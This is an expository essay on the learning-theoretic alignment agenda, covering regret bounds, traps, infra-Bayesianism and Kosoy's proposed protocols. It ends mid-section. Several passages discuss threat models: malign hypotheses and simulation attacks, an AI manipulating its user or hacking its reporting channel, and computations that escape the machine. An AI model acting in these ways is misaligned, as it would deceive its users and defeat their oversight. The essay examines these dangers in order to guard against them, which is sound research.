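# Can the algorithms of the learning-theoretic alignment agenda be built, and would their guarantees survive?

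## The learning-theoretic agenda and what a regret bound promises

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, first set it out in 2018 and restated it in 2023. The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world from experience and use them to plan. With such a theory, researchers could specify an AI design, state assumptions about the world and the user, and prove that the design behaves well whenever those assumptions hold. Many of the proofs are regret bounds, which are upper limits on how much an agent loses because it doesn't know at the start what world it is in. Kosoy has also sketched an alignment protocol called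 physicalist superimitation, which would build on the theory. In this protocol, an AI infers a user's goals and pursues them.

Engineers build today's large models differently. They choose an architecture and a training objective, adjust the parameters until the model scores well, and then test it in whatever situations they can think of. These tests miss the situations the engineers did not think of. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere because the inputs shift, an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt, the reward was wrong, or human oversight fails.

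Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that more testing will not close this gap by itself, because without a theory nobody can be confident how results carry over to new domains, scales and algorithms. A proof still leaves doubt, but the doubt is more manageable because one has to trust the assumptions of a model instead of a long series of heuristic steps, each of which might be wrong. Kosoy compares this to cybersecurity, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password.

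The same essay makes a bolder argument about any aspect of intelligent agency that researchers do not understand. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it if they don't understand part of what they are building. The argument is somewhat hasty, since a poorly understood ability might be harmless, but it explains why the agenda spends so much effort on questions that look remote from any actual product.

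### AIXI and its faults

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, so that simple explanations count for more. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Kosoy wants to repair five things in it:

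- No computer can run AIXI, since it has to consider all programs, including those that never halt.
- AIXI does best on average over its own weighted collection of worlds, which guarantees nothing about any particular world, and an agent only ever lives in one.
- Its goals concern only what it observes. People care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria.
- It judges a hypothesis simple if the agent's own inputs are simple to describe. Physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields, and the same laws rewritten as rules about the colours on one person's retina would be horribly complicated.
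- It describes an ideal agent and offers no way to recognise an imperfect one, which an AI would need in order to learn values from a human being.

### Regret

The usual way to get guarantees about particular worlds is to bound regret. In each round, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent calculates a reward from the two. The history is the record of all rounds so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives, for any history and next action, the probabilities of the next observation. A policy π gives, for any history, the probabilities of the next action. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an especially convenient kind of environment, the world is always in some state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The reward depends only on the state and the action.

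The agent does not know μ. Its designers give it a hypothesis class H, the set of environments it should be able to handle, and perhaps also a prior ζ, which assigns a weight to each environment in H before any data arrive. Write R for the total reward over T rounds and E for an expected value. The regret of policy π in environment μ is

Reg(π, μ, T) = max over π′ of E(R | π′, μ) − E(R | π, μ).

The first term is what an agent would earn if it had known μ all along, and the second is what this agent earns. Bayesian regret averages the difference over the prior:

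BReg(π, T) = sum over μ in H of ζ(μ) · Reg(π, μ, T).

A class is learnable if, for every environment in it, the same learning method brings regret per round down to zero as T grows. (The method may use a different policy for each T.)

Suppose a player faces two slot machines. One pays a coin in 60 per cent of rounds and the other in 50 per cent, but the player does not know which is which. Always choosing the worse machine loses an average of 0.1 coins a round compared with always choosing the better one, or 1,000 coins over 10,000 rounds. Learning theorists call such problems bandits, and good algorithms for them have regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even in the worst case. Up to a constant factor, that is a loss of about 100 coins over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds it is about 1,000 coins, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse machine.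 *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives a recipe that works for any finite class of bandits: play whatever has done best on average so far, and try the alternatives less and less often.

Matolcsi also explains that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member some weight, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret will learn the class. Finding that policy usually takes an infeasible amount of computation. But an algorithm can have low regret without being the best possible one, so a low-regret algorithm might still be feasible to build.

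Regret is measured relative to the best available option, so low regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If both machines pay almost nothing, a player with no regret still earns almost nothing. An agent whose reward encodes the wrong goal can also have low regret and pursue that goal very competently, so a regret bound is at most one part of an alignment guarantee.

The other limit is how fast an agent can learn. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy imagines a terminal that gives a reward once the agent has typed a secret password of n + 1 binary digits. After a wrong entry, the agent has to start again. A description of this world takes only about n bits, and an agent that knew the password could type it in n + 1 steps. Learning the password takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 40 is about a trillion. So no algorithm can have regret that grows only polynomially with the length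 of the world's description, even where every mistake is reversible. Kosoy suggests counting the password as luck, since no method short of brute force could infer it, and measuring regret only on what an agent could have learned by cleverer means. In 2023 this was still a direction for research.

### Traps

Many mistakes are irreversible. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In environment 1, action A leads to a state with reward −1 forever, and action B leads to a state with reward +1 forever. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent must choose before it has observed anything. If it picks A with probability p, its regret over time T is 2pT in environment 1 and 2(1 − p)T in environment 2. These add up to 2T for any p, so regret is at least T in at least one of the environments. A class that contains both environments is therefore not learnable, because no policy can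 avoid regret that grows linearly with time in at least one of them.

An action like this, whose bad consequences nobody can undo, is a trap. Most regret bounds for MDPs rule out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The real world plainly violates this assumption, and Matolcsi gives death as an example. Other agents also violate it, because they remember what was done to them. The Bayesian ideal is well defined even with traps, but the designers can't simply fall back on it, because approximating it is then NP-hard and so almost certainly infeasible in general.

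### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

A regret bound covers the environments in the hypothesis class H. Learning theorists call a setting nonrealizable when the true environment is not in H, which is normal for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact Markov model of the world would have an astronomical number of states, and the world's computational complexity far exceeds that of any agent inside it. Even a small world can be nonrealizable if it contains other learners. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if both play it, each faces an opponent outside H.

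How much harm this does depends on the case. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, imagines an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads. Its forecast for heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If the flips instead come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the agent never improves. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up, and the next run, which is twice as long, consists entirely of the other side.

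An algorithm with low regret on a broad class of hypotheses can still do badly just outside it. Matolcsi gives an example in which one action is always bad, another is always good, and the agent's hypotheses are all bandits. The agent plays the bad action as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern breaks after two rounds on average, and no other bandit keeps it going much longer, so the policy has tiny regret on the whole class. In a world where the observations really do alternate, however, it plays the bad action forever. A larger class only moves the problem to a less obvious pattern, such as one based on the square-free numbers. Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is unclear why anyone would end up with such an agent. But a guarantee is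 supposed to rule out contrived failures too, and this regret bound doesn't rule out any failures outside the class.

A reader commenting on Gelb's essay questioned whether nonrealizability is unavoidable, arguing that an agent need not be able to simulate a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of points that are all connected to each other) or the size of the largest set of points with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a single query can tell them apart, because on a fully connected graph with n points the first is n and the second is 1. The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that nobody can expect to write down a class that is both feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right in practice, though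 it is a judgement about plausible classes rather than a theorem.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as an answer to nonrealizability. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy said that ordinary Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because every hypothesis they can work with is simple. Infra-Bayesianism allows incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis may be a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions within it. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) For example, the world might be an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains all distributions with that property. The agent can learn and exploit this regularity whatever the odd-numbered bits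 are, even if they are uncomputable.

The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set. Gelb illustrates this with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each with even odds. A powerful predictor, Omega, decides which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega foresees his answers and, whenever it can, asks a question he will get wrong. Bob wins only when he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. She declines because any bet she could make has a worst case in which she loses money.

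Regret changes accordingly. In the bandit version, which Kosoy and Pathak call robust bandits, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each action x, and an adversary may pick a different distribution P from that set in every round. With r for the reward, the worst-case value of an action and the value of the whole hypothesis are

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E(r | x, P), and V = max over x of v(x).

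Regret over T rounds is T · V minus the expected total reward, where V belongs to the true hypothesis.

This is a weaker promise than before. Suppose the true hypothesis in the slot-machine example is only that machine A pays at least 50 per cent of the time and machine B at least 40 per cent, with rates that may change from round to round. V is then 0.5, and a learner with a regret of 100 earns at least 4,900 coins in 10,000 rounds. If B in fact paid 90 per cent of the time throughout, the learner could miss out on about 4,100 coins and still satisfy the bound. The guarantee improves if H also contains the hypothesis that B pays at least 85 per cent of the time, which is also true in this case. As Appel and Kosoy note, low regret on the whole class means doing about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows. Traps remain a separate problem, which infra-Bayesianism does not try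 to solve.

### Hypotheses that are agents

Alignment researchers worry about inner misalignment, which usually means that a learning algorithm produces a model that is itself an agent with harmful goals. In learning theory, such a model is a malign hypothesis. The example Kosoy takes most seriously comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: an AI might come to believe that it lives in a simulation run by beings who want to influence what it does. This hypothesis can fit all the data so far and then give false predictions at the one moment when they would benefit the simulators.

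A false prediction would hardly matter in a bandit problem. The agent would lose a round or two and then give the hypothesis less weight, and the regret bound already allows for that loss. In an environment with traps, a single false prediction at a well-chosen moment could lead the agent into one. Kosoy therefore wants the AI not only to have low regret but also to start from beliefs close enough to the user's that it does not converge on a hypothesis the user would have rejected.

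### What "implementable" can mean

It is easy to talk at cross purposes about whether such algorithms are implementable, because the word covers three very different demands.

The weakest requirement is that some program can carry out the algorithm in finite time. AIXI does not meet it. Limiting the running time of the programs AIXI considers makes it computable, but the resulting agent typically still needs an infeasible amount of computation.

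Theorists therefore usually ask for polynomial time, meaning a running time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most a polynomial in that length, multiplied by T raised to some fixed power below 1. The condition on the power excludes an impractically slow learner that postpones its long calculations until so many rounds have passed that the computing time is small relative to the amount of data. Such a learner would be useless, even though its regret per round would eventually go to zero.

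It also matters what the running time is polynomial in. Known algorithms handle MDPs in time polynomial in the number of states, but a world of 20 objects, each in one of 10 conditions, already has 10²⁰ states. Kosoy's plan for physicalist superimitation therefore has several stages. The first requires at most that models be computable, the next requires time polynomial in the number of states (or polynomial memory), and a later one requires time polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description. A regret bound alone does not show that an algorithm is efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for a large family of infra-Bayesian bandits but left open when any algorithm could achieve them efficiently. Two years later, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for one special case.

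A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, for example if its running time grows as the tenth power of the input size. In the most demanding sense, an algorithm is implementable only if it can compete with trained networks, with similar abilities and using similar resources. Kosoy calls any shortfall from this standard alignment overhead, and names three possible sources of it in physicalist superimitation: the unusual loss function, the adjustments to the prior that deal with traps, and further adjustments for computations that have side effects. In 2023 Kosoy thought that the overhead might be small, or that someone might prove a large one unavoidable, and wanted better models before deciding.

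## The proposed alignment protocols and what each would have to compute

Delegative reinforcement learning is the least ambitious of Kosoy's protocols, and it has a proof and an algorithm of about forty lines. Physicalist superimitation is the most ambitious, and nobody knows how to run it. Among the protocols in between, those that rely less on a faultless human or address more unusual dangers are harder to compute, and less has been proved about them.

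### Delegative reinforcement learning

No agent can avoid a trap it knows nothing about, so someone has to supply that knowledge. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, does this by letting the agent hand individual decisions to a human adviser. (Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error.) Most earlier proofs that allow for traps split time into episodes and start afresh after each one. Algorithms that achieve low regret in this episodic sense on broad classes of environments enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable for a simulated robot, but not for surgery or flying a spaceship.

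In each round, the agent sees the current state and either acts or delegates to an adviser. If it delegates, the adviser picks one of the same actions and the agent sees which. The agent knows the possible states, the actions and the rewards. It starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each combining transition probabilities for the world with a guess about how the adviser behaves in it. The proof assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above some ε, which may be small.

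The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis still in play. If all of them give the adviser some chance of taking this action in this state, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the adviser's choice.
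4. Drop any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis the agent is following, take only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the fixed period ends, and delegate when there are none.

The check works because a sane adviser never steps into a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe, even if the agent has never seen the adviser take it. In the earlier example, A and B swap roles between two environments. Suppose the agent picks environment 1, where B is the good action. The adviser would never choose B in environment 2, so B fails the check and the agent delegates. The adviser then chooses B, which rules out environment 2, so the agent needs to delegate only once.

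The expected number of delegations is also limited, to at most the order of ln N / (ηε). The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, or when they leave no action that is certain to be safe, so each delegation gives it information. On average, a delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by an amount at least proportional to ηε, and the agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty.

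The regret bound uses discounted rewards, where a reward n rounds ahead counts γⁿ as much as one now. The effective horizon is then T = 1/(1 − γ). With suitable settings, total regret grows at most as T^(3/4) and the number of delegations roughly as T^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss per round falls to a tenth and the agent asks about ten times as many questions. More exactly, for a long enough horizon the average loss per round is at most

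C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) / T]^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions, t reflects the cost of a mistake that the agent can recover from, and C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. This is a real achievement, because an agent that always delegated would not satisfy it. In a bandit problem, where every action is safe, even an adviser who chooses at random counts as sane. The agent has to become better than its adviser, and the theorem guarantees that it does.

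With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, C = 1 and t = 0, the bound falls below the worst possible loss only when T exceeds about 46 million rounds. With a thousand hypotheses, T has to exceed 10²⁰, so the bound isn't useful for an agent that considers many hypotheses about the world. An actual run might do far better than the bound, and Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

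The agent solves N Markov decision processes in advance, one for each hypothesis, and then goes through the list of hypotheses in every round. This takes time polynomial in N and in the numbers of states and actions. The difficulty is the length of the list, since thirty unknown yes-or-no facts already produce about a billion hypotheses. The designers also have to fix the threshold and the length of the periods for a particular horizon.

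The safety guarantee is also probabilistic. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, with probability up to η(N − 1), and after that nothing protects it from traps. The theorem does not cover an adviser who usually, but not always, avoids traps.

### Timeline-driven learning

Few human advisers never make a fatal mistake. In 2021 Kosoy sketched a successor, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, that makes do with a fallible one. It aims at what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle: by the user's own beliefs, the AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user carried on alone. Formally, the AI's expected shortfall compared with the unaided user has to stay below a small number whenever one measures the outcome. (Kosoy later noted that the first version was not entirely right and posted a better one.)

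The user works on a long, hard task, such as building a defence against malign AI. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, explains the scheme by imagining that the user and the AI share one keyboard, so either can type at any moment. The user keeps reporting a timeline, which gives the chances of success and failure by each future date if the user continues without help. The AI learns to predict what the user would do next and would later report.

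An AI that aimed for optimistic reports would be dangerous, because it could get them by manipulating the user or hacking the channel. In Byrnes's example, the AI gets the user to eat a cannabis brownie, which makes the user more hopeful but less likely to succeed. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure and limits it by quantilisation. The AI draws a few plans from the user's own likely behaviour and picks the one with the best predicted report, rather than searching for the best possible plan. If the user has at most a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous plan in the next hour, picking the best of five draws raises this to at most 5 per cent. In general, choosing among the best fraction φ of plans multiplies the risk by at most 1/φ. The AI takes over the keyboard only if the expected gain outweighs the added risk.

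The plans have to be short. On a hard task the user expects to fail eventually, so most long plans that lead to an optimistic report may do so by corrupting the user. But the user rarely expects to fail within the next hour, so the AI can make a small improvement, get a new report from a user who is very probably still uncorrupted, and repeat.

But small risks add up. At 5 per cent an hour, the chance of at least one disaster in twenty hours is about 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at 1 per cent an hour. The selection would have to be much gentler than in Byrnes's illustration, or the user's own risk much lower. One commenter also worried that an AI with better foresight than the user could reach a goal of its own through a series of steps that each look like something a human would do. Kosoy answered that the AI has no distant goal in this scheme, because each step aims only at the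 user's evaluation at the end of that step. The commenter accepted this but noted how heavily the scheme relies on the user's estimates. That seems right, since the adviser can now make errors but must know how likely they are.

Kosoy offers the scheme as an existence proof that an AI could obey the principle and still outperform the user. The scheme has no full theorem like the one for delegation, and no algorithm for the hardest part, which is predicting the outcomes of the user's plans more accurately than the user can.

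### Dangers in the AI's own reasoning

Both of these protocols treat hypotheses as passive descriptions and thinking as harmless. Kosoy doubts both assumptions.

An AI could come to favor Christiano's simulation hypothesis because it may be simpler to specify than the true one. An agent like AIXI describes the world through its own inputs, so each hypothesis has to specify where in the universe the agent's camera is and how the light that reaches it becomes numbers, as well as the laws of physics. Kosoy and Appel call this extra information a bridge rule. Simulators can make their bridge rule short, since they decide what to simulate and how to feed it in. If this saves 20 bits, the simulation hypothesis starts with about a million times the weight of the true one, and observations won't correct the error until it is too late. The argument is speculative and requires an AI that can work out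 in some detail what the simulators would want, but a proof of safety would have to deal with it.

A capable AI would run many programs as it thinks, for instance to test its plans. Nearly all would only return an answer, but one might exploit a flaw in the hardware or contain a simulated agent that finds a way out of the computer. An AI that assumes its computations have no side effects could then fall into a trap just by running a program. Kosoy has suggested varying the exact code the AI runs and cutting the AI off from outside observations while it learns. Another idea is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow. No theorem yet shows that these measures are enough.

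### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, since renamed formal computational realism, to describe the world without giving any agent a special place in it. A computational universe γ is a list that assigns an output to each program under consideration, such as 63 to a program that multiplies 7 by 9. Most possible lists contain wrong answers. A physical state φ is a complete history of the physical universe according to some theory. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs (γ, φ), so it can express connections between mathematics and physics, for instance that a certain screen displays whatever a certain program outputs.

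A physicalist agent cares about which programs the universe runs, including those that amount to people having experiences. The bridge transform works out which programs these are from a hypothesis. Each pair in the hypothesis consists of a computational universe γ, which lists the outputs of programs, and a physical history. The transform adds a set α of computational universes, including γ, that are all compatible with that history. If every list in α gives the same output for a program, the history depends on that output, and the universe has run the program. If one list gives 16 for 7 × 9 and another gives 42, nothing in the universe has multiplied 7 by 9, not even a grid of 7 by 9 tiles.

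A set α is too large if replacing γ with another member of α, while keeping the physical history fixed, gives a pair that the hypothesis rules out. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. If a screen copies the program's output and shows 0, α cannot contain the list in which the output is 1, because the screen would then show 1. So the universe is running the program. If the screen shows 0 whatever the program outputs, α may contain both lists, and the program need not be running.

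This construction needs infra-Bayesian uncertainty. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would conclude that more or less every program is always running.

The original transform was flawed because it rejected sets that were too large but never sets that were too small. The agent therefore always had to allow for the possibility that more programs were running. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted some program not to run, it would have to assume that the program was running whatever it did. It could act only on preferences that obeyed a monotonicity principle, which says that the more programs the universe runs, the better. Destroying the universe would always be the worst outcome, and creating a separate world could never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. One reader pointed out to Kosoy that most people can easily imagine fates worse than death.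 Every answer that Kosoy knew of at the time required accepting something philosophically strange.

In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a repair, with mathematics by Kosoy, called the "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the largest sets that the test allows and adds back only what consistency requires. A program counts as running only if the hypothesis forces it to run. When the screen shows 0 regardless, the agent concludes that the program isn't running. Ogren proves that the transform always produces a coherent hypothesis about which programs run, and that it can produce every such hypothesis.

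It still has an odd consequence. If the agent became certain that the program outputs 0, it would have to conclude that the program was running after all, so more specific beliefs can add possibilities instead of removing them. This seems a much smaller problem than monotonicity.

Monotonicity had been the biggest objection to the framework. Ogren thinks the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, since nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent. Kosoy has drafted a definition of what such an agent should learn, in which a learning module experiments with programs on a simulator and then writes the program that will deal with the outside world. Kosoy expects that an agent will still be unable to learn confidently that a program isn't running, though it can learn that one is.

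Direct computation is feasible only in toy examples. Ten programs with yes-or-no outputs give 1,024 computational universes, which form about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets α. A practical agent would need a compact way to handle them.

### Physicalist superimitation

Superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals better than that agent can. Kosoy's protocol applies this idea to a human user:

1. For each hypothesis in the prior, find all the agents in that universe.
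2. Identify the user among them. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, which says how much the user values each possible outcome.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole prior, where each hypothesis counts the utility of its own user.

A more elaborate version also infers each possible user's beliefs and has the possible users bargain over the policy.

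Finding the agents requires a measure of how agent-like a program is. Kosoy's tentative definition is

g(π) = max over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here U is a utility function and M is a universal computer, which fixes a simplicity prior over worlds. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on U under that prior. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. So a policy counts as an agent if there is a goal that is short to describe but that only a long program could pursue as well as the policy does. This deals with the old objection that any behaviour is perfect for some goal. A rock perfectly achieves the goal of doing what that rock does, but describing this goal takes as many bits as describing the rock's behaviour, so the difference is zero.

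No program can compute K in general. One can search for shorter programs but can't always show that no shorter one exists, because no general method can determine which candidates will halt.

K also ignores running time, which may be a worse problem. A program that searches through every possible game of chess is very short and plays at least as well as a grandmaster, though it would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. Because such a program exists, the grandmaster gets a low score as an agent who wants to win at chess, when the score ought to be high. When a reader raised a general version of this objection, Kosoy replied that the present definition is only a toy model, and that a realistic one should rest on a frugal universal prior, which would favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough for the real world and still permit efficient learning and planning. Nobody has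 found such a prior yet, so the protocol's first step depends on an unsolved problem.

Kosoy's protocol identifies the user by cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room with one person, who sees everything it outputs and whom it watches through a camera, then early on no other agent is in such a tight causal loop with it. The AI adopts the goals the user had before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind. This works only if the threshold for agency is set correctly and no other agent is in the room. A critic objected that simulators might arrange an even tighter loop and pass for the user. Kosoy replied that any agent in a tight enough loop counts as a user, so a hypothesis containing both a simulator and the real user fails step 2.

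Inferring the user's goals is no easier. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function. A reader pointed out that changing the utility of outcomes the agent never brings about can leave its best behaviour unchanged. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and looked for a weaker version. Another problem is that exact inference is plausible only for a perfect agent, whose performance an AI could not improve. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the AI's advantage. Kosoy hopes that this advantage can come from faster computing.

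### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it does roughly what maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI's starting beliefs therefore have to be close to the user's, even if it later learns much more. Simulation hypotheses could drive the two sets of beliefs apart. Suppose Alice has much more influence on the world than Bob. Simulators have more reason to deceive Alice, so if both reason like AIXI, Alice will take the idea of being in a simulation much more seriously than Bob will. A powerful AI would differ from its user in the same way.

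Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents don't have this problem. If two of them live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence, they should come to similar beliefs. Alice watches Bob closely, so anyone who simulates her surroundings also has to simulate Bob. A physicalist cares about which programs run, so Bob has to take that simulation into account just as Alice does. The conjecture implies only that they will give the simulation hypothesis similar weight, not that either will reject it. This is enough for alignment in Kosoy's sense, though it might not reassure users much.

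The simulators might need only a crude copy of Bob, one that Bob wouldn't recognise as himself. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be good enough to fool Alice, and that the agent detector could accept crude copies too. It is also unclear whether humans are physicalist agents. If they aren't, Kosoy suggests a "transcartesian" AI, which gives the user, instead of itself, the special place in the universe. Such an AI might wrongly accept a simulation hypothesis, but so would the user. Finally, the agents' priors are similar rather than identical, and in a world with traps the agents may not survive long enough for evidence to remove the difference.

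All this specifies a function for the AI to optimise but, as Kosoy explicitly says, not how to optimise it. Nobody would list every hypothesis and search each one for agents. For small Markov decision processes, feasible algorithms already approach the Bayesian ideal without calculating it, and Kosoy hopes that something similar will work here. Those algorithms show that an intractable definition can have a practical algorithm, but they are little evidence that this one does. Kosoy expects to need substantial further progress on the theory before even starting to describe the algorithm.

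| Protocol | Danger it addresses | Status of proof | Status of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Traps | Regret bound proved for finite lists of hypotheses and a sane adviser | Explicit; practical only for short lists and small worlds |
| Timeline-driven learning | Traps with a fallible user; manipulation of the user | Formal aim and a sketched argument | Outline only; needs an unspecified predictor of the user |
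| Infra-Bayesian physicalism (the framework for superimitation) | Simulation hypotheses that exploit the agent's special place in its own model | Basic properties proved; no regret bound | None beyond toy examples |
| Physicalist superimitation | Wrong goals and malign hypotheses | Informal; depends on unproved conjectures | Unknown; the current agency measure is uncomputable |

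## The view that efficient algorithms with guarantees can be found

Kosoy argues that an ideal nobody can compute may have a practical algorithm that comes close to it, as small Markov decision processes show. Suppose one has 10 states and 2 actions, and the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. An exact Bayesian agent would consider every possible table of probabilities, and its plans would allow for everything it might learn later. Each step can go 20 ways (2 actions times 10 next states), so there are about 10²⁶ possible futures over twenty steps. A practical learner counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, which takes 200 numbers. From time to time it draws one table at random, favouring tables that fit the counts, works out the best policy for that table and follows it for a while. If the table is wrong in a way that matters, the outcomes soon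 correct the counts. As long as there are no traps, the average loss per round goes to zero, so in the long run this learner does about as well as the exact Bayesian agent without listing the hypotheses or searching the futures.

With a prior that favours simple worlds, the same trick works only if someone can compute the best policy. A world drawn at random from this prior is probably simple, and its best policy then has a short description too, since "the best policy for this world" adds only a fixed number of bits. But a short description does not guarantee that anyone can compute the policy, so Kosoy needs a rich family of worlds in which planning is still feasible.

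*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some general guarantee lies behind intelligent behaviour, since a set of tricks for one environment would probably not work so far outside it. One can add that brains manage this with limited computing power in a world with an astronomical number of states, so some feasible method must exist for worlds like ours. This is decent evidence that an algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that anyone can prove things about it, because a brain may rely on regularities that nobody ever manages to write down as a hypothesis class.

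### The frugal universal prior

The feasible learners known in 2023 had three shortcomings. They had to assume that the world contains no traps, most of them did not favour simple hypotheses, and none could express a sophisticated model of the real world. Some went beyond small tables of states, for example by assuming that the transition probabilities depend linearly on a list of features, but they had much the same faults. Kosoy's name for what is missing is a frugal universal prior (strictly, a family of priors), and it has to meet four requirements:

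1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find an approximately optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and the length of the hypothesis's description.
4. In the absence of traps, there is a learning algorithm with a good regret bound that runs in time polynomial in the length of the history.

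AIXI's prior meets only the first two requirements, while priors over small MDPs meet only the others. Capping the running time of AIXI's programs is not enough, because a world can be easy to simulate and still very hard to plan in. For instance, if the agent sees only part of the world's state, simulating a step takes polynomial time, but finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Kosoy suspects that caps on running time work badly because they are unrelated to how a program is built from parts.

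The fourth requirement is probably stricter than the third. Kosoy and Pathak confirmed in 2026 that, for robust bandits, the third can be met without the fourth. They constructed a class in which planning is easy once the agent knows the true hypothesis, but learning is computationally hard. A language in which every world has an easily computed best policy would therefore not be enough on its own.

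The second requirement is less demanding for the infra-Bayesian version of the prior that Kosoy also wants, which would need only true and useful partial descriptions of the universe.

### Why structure matters

Structure can make an environment compact to describe, even when it has too many states for the known MDP algorithms. Ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states, and a full table of transition probabilities would have 10²⁰ entries for every action. If the objects don't affect one another, ten tables of 100 entries each are enough, or 1,000 numbers per action.

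Real objects do affect one another, but not all of them all the time, and Kosoy's bet is that the world has enough structure of this kind for an agent to exploit. It may consist of parts in different places, or of processes that run on different scales of space and time. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, add an argument from machine learning. Existing algorithms cope with environments far too complicated for any table of states, and their resources are much too small to grow with the number of states, so if they approximate reinforcement learning over such models at all, they must be using some structure that saves space. (Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning already amounts to learning with a frugal universal prior.)

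The task is then to find a language for describing structured worlds such that a world with a short description is also easy to plan in. Kosoy calls this a frugal compositional language. There were three candidates in 2023, and the right answer may combine several of them.

### Compositional polytope MDPs

This is the only candidate that has an efficient planning method. It uses two operations to build larger worlds from small, trap-free MDPs.

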